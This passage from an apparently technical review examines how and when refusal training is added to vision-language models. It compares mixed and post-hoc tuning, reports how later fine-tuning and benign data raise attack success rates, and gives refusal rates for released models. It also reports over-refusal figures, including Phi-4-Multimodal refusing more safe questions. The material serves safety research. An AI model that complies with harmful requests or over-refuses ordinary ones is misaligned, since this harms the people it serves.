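| Internal signs that a request is harmful | Weak or missing | Present, but overridden |
| Harmless training data without refusals | Damage depends on how much the data change the model | Damage is likely from any such data |

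The speed of repair supports compliance bias as the explanation. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples brought ASR back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Bianchi and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 safety examples for a large improvement in a model that had never learned to refuse. However, fast relearning doesn't prove that nothing was lost. Guo and colleagues also checked the repaired models' usefulness with exam-style questions, which would reveal little about over-refusal.

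Guo and colleagues also decoded each layer's activations as if that layer were the last, to see which opening words the model favored at that point. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended higher. Copying the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal. This is weak evidence of where the damage occurred, because the final activation almost directly determines the next word, so copying it would restore most of the behavior wherever the damage was.

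VisionReasoner also seems to detect harmful requests and comply anyway. Before safety tuning, its written reasoning supported refusing 64.5% of requests to pick out a person by stereotype, yet it returned a location for more than 99% of them. The model may never have learned to refuse in this format, so the result doesn't show that earlier training had been overridden.

Lee and colleagues' own tests are evidence against general forgetting. Across seven language benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, math and other languages, their model averaged 51.4% both before and after visual instruction tuning. These results don't rule out forgetting limited to safety, since refusal could be unusually fragile.

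Wang and colleagues trained models on refusals of harmless biomedical questions, and the results give some support to two explanations. The training worked on image tests, which fits a compliance bias, but had a weak effect on text, which fits some real forgetting.

Training data without refusals do not always weaken refusal, so a simple version of the compliance-bias explanation, in which they always do, is too crude. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, fine-tuned text models on harmless datasets and then on the same datasets with the answers rewritten as tidy, itemized lists, without adding refusals. Tuning on OpenPlatypus, a set of science and math questions, raised Mistral's ASR on plain harmful questions from 16.0% to 46.7%, while tuning on the rewritten version lowered it to 12.2%. Rewriting lowered ASR in most cases, but Qwen2's was 5.7% after tuning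 on a rewritten programming dataset, compared with 3.2% for the original.

Li and colleagues conclude that models prefer certain answer formats. Another possibility is that the rewritten answers, which came from an aligned Llama model, changed the tuned models less because they were closer to what those models would have written anyway. In either case, the form of ordinary answers affects refusal. Visual instruction data contain many one-word answers, unlike a chat model's usual replies, so part of the damage may come from the form of the answers and not just from the absence of refusals.

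### Theory of joint and sequential training

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, prove that doing these two kinds of training in sequence can be worse for text models than doing them jointly. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, and preference learning trains it to favor the better of two answers. They measure how far the final model's weighted average of the two losses is above the lowest possible value.

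For some datasets, this shortfall provably never disappears under sequential training, however long each stage lasts and whatever weight each task has. If training instead picks one of the two tasks at random at each step, the shortfall shrinks toward zero and is at most proportional to log T / √T after T steps. The proof assumes a simplified model in which fixed features determine the probability of each answer.

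Their experiments with Llama-3-8B are consistent with this. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the sequentially trained model's answers to reference answers 57–66% of the time, and the jointly trained model's 82–88% of the time. Scores on a knowledge test differed by less than a point.

The theorem seems to favor mixed tuning, but it applies only loosely. It proves that bad datasets exist but doesn't show that VLGuard and LLaVA's data are among them. It also assumes two long stages of equal length, whereas a post-hoc run is far shorter than the visual instruction tuning before it. The theorem describes post-hoc tuning on VLGuard alone better than the usual recipe, which adds benign data to the second stage and so makes that stage partly joint. It may describe the original problem best, since developers train a chat model to refuse and then put it through a long stage that doesn't train refusal.

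The guarantee for joint training is also limited, because it covers only convergence to the best compromise for the chosen weights. Safety has a weight of only 0.3% in LLaVA-1.5's mixed run, so if the tasks conflict, the best compromise could still be an unsafe model.

The order of training can matter even between two kinds of refusal. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, trained three text models to decline both harmful questions and questions whose answers they couldn't know. Training on safety first gave high rates of safety refusal but substantially reduced general ability. Training on knowledge first preserved general ability and still taught both kinds of refusal.

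The two kinds of refusal had similar directions inside the models, with peak cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79. Training order can still matter when the internal directions are similar. Each stage used its own dataset and training method, so the result may depend on those particular methods.

### Which repair survives later fine-tuning

People who download a model often fine-tune it again, so a safety repair may not last, even if ASR is zero at release. Guo and colleagues showed this with two text models. They gave the models extra training on either 256 or 10,000 refusals, which lowered ASR to zero in every case. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly, both public instruction sets. The table gives ASR after this fine-tuning.

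| Model and harmless data | No extra refusals (%) | 256 refusals (%) | 10,000 refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 75.4 | 85.7 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 66.9 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 63.6 | 72.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 73.6 | 79.6 | 67.8 |

In all four comparisons, the models trained on 256 extra refusals ended up less safe than those trained on none. Training on 10,000 refusals helped slightly in three of the four. LoRA gave better protection in short runs. With Alpaca, the Llama model trained on 10,000 refusals had an attack success rate (ASR) of only 11.0% after 100 harmless examples, but 31.2% after 5,000.

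These were all separate rounds of safety training, so they don't show whether the effects of mixing would last longer. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly, though not with refusals, in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They trained small language models on general web text, then on a specialized subject such as music, and finally on something else, such as chemistry. In some runs they mixed part of the music data into the first stage.

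When the second stage ran until the model stopped improving, early mixing barely affected how well the model learned music, but models with earlier exposure forgot less after the chemistry training. In another experiment, each model saw the music data once, and the split between the two stages varied. Models retained the most when the data was divided between the stages, although saving all of it for the second stage gave the best immediate results.

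Earlier safety interventions also had larger effects during pretraining, according to Feng and colleagues' summary of *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), adding rewritten versions of unsafe text to the pretraining data lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 38.8% to 33.6%, measured after later fine-tuning on math problems. Training only on text that was already safe raised ASR.

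If the same holds for vision-language models, safety examples mixed into visual instruction tuning should have a longer-lasting effect than those added afterward, even when both models score equally well at first. The analogy is uncertain, because visual instruction tuning is much shorter than pretraining and comes after the language model has already learned to refuse. Still, it suggests that developers who control the whole process could use both methods, mixing in some refusals and saving others for a short final run. A first test that needs little compute would be to fine-tune Zong and colleagues' mixed and post-hoc versions of LLaVA-1.5 on the same harmless data, then check whether the two still refuse at similar rates.

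## What released models show and what their developers report

In 2024, open vision-language models answered most harmful requests about pictures. Some models available in 2026 refuse most such requests when they reply in text, but comply with many of them when asked to respond by marking a place in the picture. Developers describe adding safety data at various points in training, often at more than one. They rarely report what share of the training data it makes up, and none appears to compare adding it during visual instruction tuning with adding it afterward.

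### Ten open models in 2024

Zong and colleagues ran the VLGuard test set on ten open models as their developers had released them. The last column shows how often GPT-4V, acting as judge, preferred a model's answer to a harmless request over GPT-4V's own answer.

| Model | Language model inside | Harmful requests about harmless images answered (%) | Requests about harmful images answered (%) | Preferred to GPT-4V (%) |
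|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | Vicuna-7B v1.1 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 9.9 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | Vicuna-13B v1.1 | 96.4 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| Otter | MPT-7B | 98.9 | 47.6 | 5.3 |
| CogVLM | Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 19.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Llama-2-7B | 72.2 | 67.9 | 16.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 87.5 | 72.6 | 18.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Vicuna-13B v1.5 | 80.7 | 55.9 | 21.5 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Llama-2-Chat-7B | 88.2 | 87.3 | 12.2 |
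| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen-7B | 88.0 | 42.4 | 13.2 |
| InternLM-XComposer | InternLM-7B | 61.8 | 44.8 | 14.7 |

Every model in the survey answered more than 60% of the harmful requests about harmless images. Weak refusal was common, but the survey doesn't establish that missing safety data caused it, because the models differ in many other ways and the survey doesn't list the safety data used to train them, only their underlying language models. Better evidence comes from the same group's training runs, where adding VLGuard to LLaVA-1.5's data nearly eliminated these answers.

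Starting from a chat model with safety training wasn't enough to prevent harmful answers. MiniGPT-v2 is built on Llama-2-Chat, which refuses nearly all harmful text requests, yet it answered 88.2% of the harmful requests about harmless images. mPLUG-Owl2 answered fewer, 72.2%, although its listed language model is the base version of Llama 2, which has no chat or safety training. It probably learned to refuse during later training, so we can't assume that all ten models were trained without examples of refusals. CogVLM and LLaVA-1.5-7B use the same version of Vicuna, but their rates differ by 19 percentage points.

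Some of the rates may overstate the danger. Otter answered 98.9% of these requests but did worst on harmless ones, so many of its answers may have been too poor to help anyone do harm. Word matching would still count those answers as successful attacks.

### Refusal rates in 2026

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* gives refusal rates on harmful requests (higher is safer) for five recent models before any extra safety tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are closed, and the other three are open. Each request came in two forms, one asking for text and the other for a location (a point or a box).

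| Model | Text: direct harm (%) | Text: stereotypes (%) | Text: harm by a robot (%) | Location: direct harm (%) | Location: stereotypes (%) | Location: harm by a robot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6 | 88.9 | 86.0 | 74.1 | 40.9 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.8 | 73.4 | 27.4 | 7.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Molmo2-8B | 45.3 | 42.3 | 39.6 | 1.6 | 21.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.0 | 88.8 | 45.7 | 9.7 | 15.0 | 4.9 |
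| VisionReasoner-7B | 41.0 | 86.1 | 20.1 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

In the newer test, the three open models refused 41% to 78% of directly harmful requests for a text answer. In the 2024 survey, the ten open models refused 1% to 38% of harmful requests about harmless images. The higher rates suggest progress, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the requests and scoring differ. Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrote existing test items into matched requests for the newer test, then judged the responses, including its own.

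The rates also don't explain why the newer models refuse more. Developers may have added safety examples with pictures, or their underlying language models may be better at applying what they learned from text.

A developer who tunes Qwen3-VL today starts with very different safety behavior than one who tuned LLaVA-1.5 in 2024. Qwen3-VL already refuses at least 78% of directly harmful requests for text answers, but only 10% of those for bounding boxes. A large set of VLGuard-style refusals would mostly train text refusal, which is already the stronger of the two, and could increase over-refusal. The closed models have the same gap between text and locations, so it isn't limited to small open models.

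Some models refuse more often when the system prompt includes a general instruction to refuse dangerous requests. With this instruction, Claude's refusal rate on directly harmful location requests rose from 74.1% to 88.8%, and Gemini's rose from 7.7% to 20.9%. VisionReasoner's fell slightly, from 3.9% to 2.7%.

### Where developers add safety data

Five technical reports give some account of safety training for models that accept images. Three of them cover Microsoft models. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes Phi-3.5-Vision, the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes Phi-4-Multimodal, and the *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger model that can reason before it answers. *VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) describes a 460-million-parameter model small enough to run on a phone. The *Gemma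 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers a family of open models from Google DeepMind.

Some developers measure training data in tokens, which are fragments of words or pieces of images.

| Model | Training that includes safety data | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | Supervised tuning, then preference learning | 33 billion multimodal tokens of all kinds in supervised tuning |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Text training of the language model, then supervised tuning with images | About 300 billion tokens of all kinds in supervised tuning with images |
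| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | Visual instruction tuning, then a shorter supervised stage | 62.8 million examples of all kinds, then 3.2 million |
| VisionPsy-Nano-460M | Final stage, after supervised tuning | 13,703 safety and replay examples, then 4,275 safety pairs and 2,138 replay examples |
| Gemma 4 | Not specified | Not specified |

Phi-4-Multimodal's recipe is closest to mixed tuning, and VisionPsy-Nano's is closest to post-hoc tuning. None of the Microsoft reports gives the safety fraction, which would be the most useful number for comparing these recipes with the experiments.

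#### Safety data early and late

Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B on safety data in two stages. The main visual instruction tuning stage included three public datasets, Hateful Memes, WildGuard and Think-in-Safety. The later stage reused these and added VLGuard, along with long documents and tasks involving several images. Microsoft also used its own safety examples.

The later stage has little in common with the post-hoc runs on LLaVA-1.5 and, in its proportions, may be closer to a short mixed run. Its peak learning rate was 0.0000007, about one-fourteenth of the rate that Zong and colleagues used when tuning all the weights, and it made a single pass over the data. If it included all 2,000 of VLGuard's refusals, they made up about 0.06% of the examples, a fifth of their share in LLaVA-1.5's mixed run. The other safety datasets would raise the total share of safety examples by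 an unknown amount.

Aneja and colleagues write that this data covers detecting hateful content and reasoning about safety as well as refusing harmful requests. A developer's count of "safety examples" could therefore be much larger than the number of refusals.

In Microsoft's automated tests, the finished model had a defect rate of 1.4% on text prompts and 4.5% on prompts with images. There are no matching figures from before the later stage, so that stage's contribution is unknown.

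The team tested data proportions for other skills. They trained a 5-billion-parameter version with different amounts of math and computer-use data, and found that adding more of one generally didn't hurt performance on the other. They call the effect of proportions of 1% or less an open problem, and mixed safety tuning often uses proportions in that range.

#### Keeping the language model frozen

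Microsoft instead protected Phi-4-Multimodal's text abilities by freezing the language model, Phi-4-Mini, and training added LoRA matrices to handle images. According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report*, this leaves performance on plain text unchanged.

XSTest results mostly support that. Phi-4-Mini refused 93.5% of the unsafe questions and Phi-4-Multimodal refused 92.0%, a difference of three questions. But refusals of safe questions rose from 20.8% to 26.4%, a difference of 14 questions. The two models should behave identically if the added matrices are switched off for plain text, so either the matrices were active during the test or the difference is noise.

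LLaVA-1.5 had changed in the opposite direction, refusing fewer questions of both kinds after visual instruction tuning. But the contrast is weak evidence for the effect of the safety examples in Phi-4-Multimodal's training data, because freezing the language model could have preserved its refusals without them.

#### Safety as the last step

Hashmi and colleagues left safety until the last of five training stages. They sampled several responses to each prompt from their own model, paired good responses with bad ones, and used preference learning to make the good ones more likely. They also included replay examples, which exercise skills from earlier stages, much as benign data do in post-hoc tuning.

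Small models may need this protection more. The team found that training a 460-million-parameter model on a narrower range of data damaged its other skills before it had finished one pass through the data, so they built some safeguard against forgetting into every stage after the first.

Safety pass rates improved in seven of eight categories, but the improvement can't be credited to the safety pairs alone. The same stage also trained the model to stop repeating itself endlessly in long answers, which could have affected how judges scored some responses.

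#### Training on pictures from the start

Developers usually build a safe chat model first and then teach it to handle images. Gemma 4 is instead pretrained on data that include images, and instruction tuning comes afterward. It may therefore have no separate visual stage that could undo earlier safety training. If so, the choice between mixing in safety examples and adding them afterward would largely be about how to order the steps of instruction tuning.

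Google DeepMind gives few details about those steps. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes removing unsafe or toxic outputs from the instruction-tuning data and mentions "train-time mitigations" without explaining them. It also describes adding examples of refusal, but their stated purpose is to reduce made-up answers. The experiments with filtered LLaVA data showed that removing harmful examples does not by itself preserve refusal, so the unexplained mitigations may matter more than the filtering.

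### One model with and without safety training

Phi-3.5-Vision provides the clearest comparison from a developer. Microsoft scored the model with and without safety training on three tests, from 0 to 10, where higher is better. The tests include RTVLM, a public test for vision-language models, and an internal Microsoft test.

| Test | Without safety training | With safety training | Qwen-VL-Chat | GPT-4V |
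|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | 4.66 | 9.10 | 8.33 | 8.90 |
| RTVLM | 3.56 | 5.44 | 4.78 | 6.81 |
| Internal | 7.06 | 8.16 | 7.27 | 8.55 |

Safety training raised all three scores, and the improvement on VLGuard is too large to dismiss as noise. This is good evidence that safety data help in full-scale development and not just in small academic experiments. But the comparison version omitted safety training from both supervised tuning and preference learning, so the results can't show which stage contributed more. The safety results also don't include an over-refusal test for this model.

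The gain on VLGuard was more than twice the gain on either of the other tests. Microsoft built its safety data to cover harm categories from public and internal benchmarks, so the training may have prepared the model better for some tests than for others.

These scores are also hard to relate to attack success rates. Qwen-VL-Chat looks fairly safe here, scoring 8.33 out of 10 on VLGuard, close to GPT-4V. It looks very unsafe in the 2024 survey, where it answered 88.0% of VLGuard's harmful requests about harmless images. Microsoft's scoring evidently measures something other than the share of requests refused, or covers a different selection of the test set.

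After safety training, Phi-3.5-Vision still sometimes solved captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, and described scam images that contained disinformation. Microsoft attributes part of the problem to skills such as reading text in images, which the model learned from ordinary instruction data. A refusal dataset would have to distinguish requests like solving a captcha from legitimate ones that use the same skill, such as reading a receipt.

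### Why released models can't settle the question of timing

Developers change many things between releases, so even a long series of models from one company is poor evidence about any single choice. Microsoft's three models differ in size, language model, training data and safety tests. Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B has a defect rate of 1.4% on text and Phi-4-Multimodal averages 4%, but nothing links that difference to the extra safety stage. Outside testing has the same limitation. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that attack success rose by 14.7 percentage points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the first Gemma generation with vision, then fell by 21.3 points in Gemma 4, but it can't establish why without details of the training.

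Developers could produce much better evidence with little additional training. Microsoft could test Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B as it was before the later stage, which would require no training if the company kept a copy. It could then repeat that stage without the safety examples to separate their effect from that of the long documents and extra images. The stage used 12 billion of the roughly 200 billion training tokens, so repeating it would use about 6% of the original training data.
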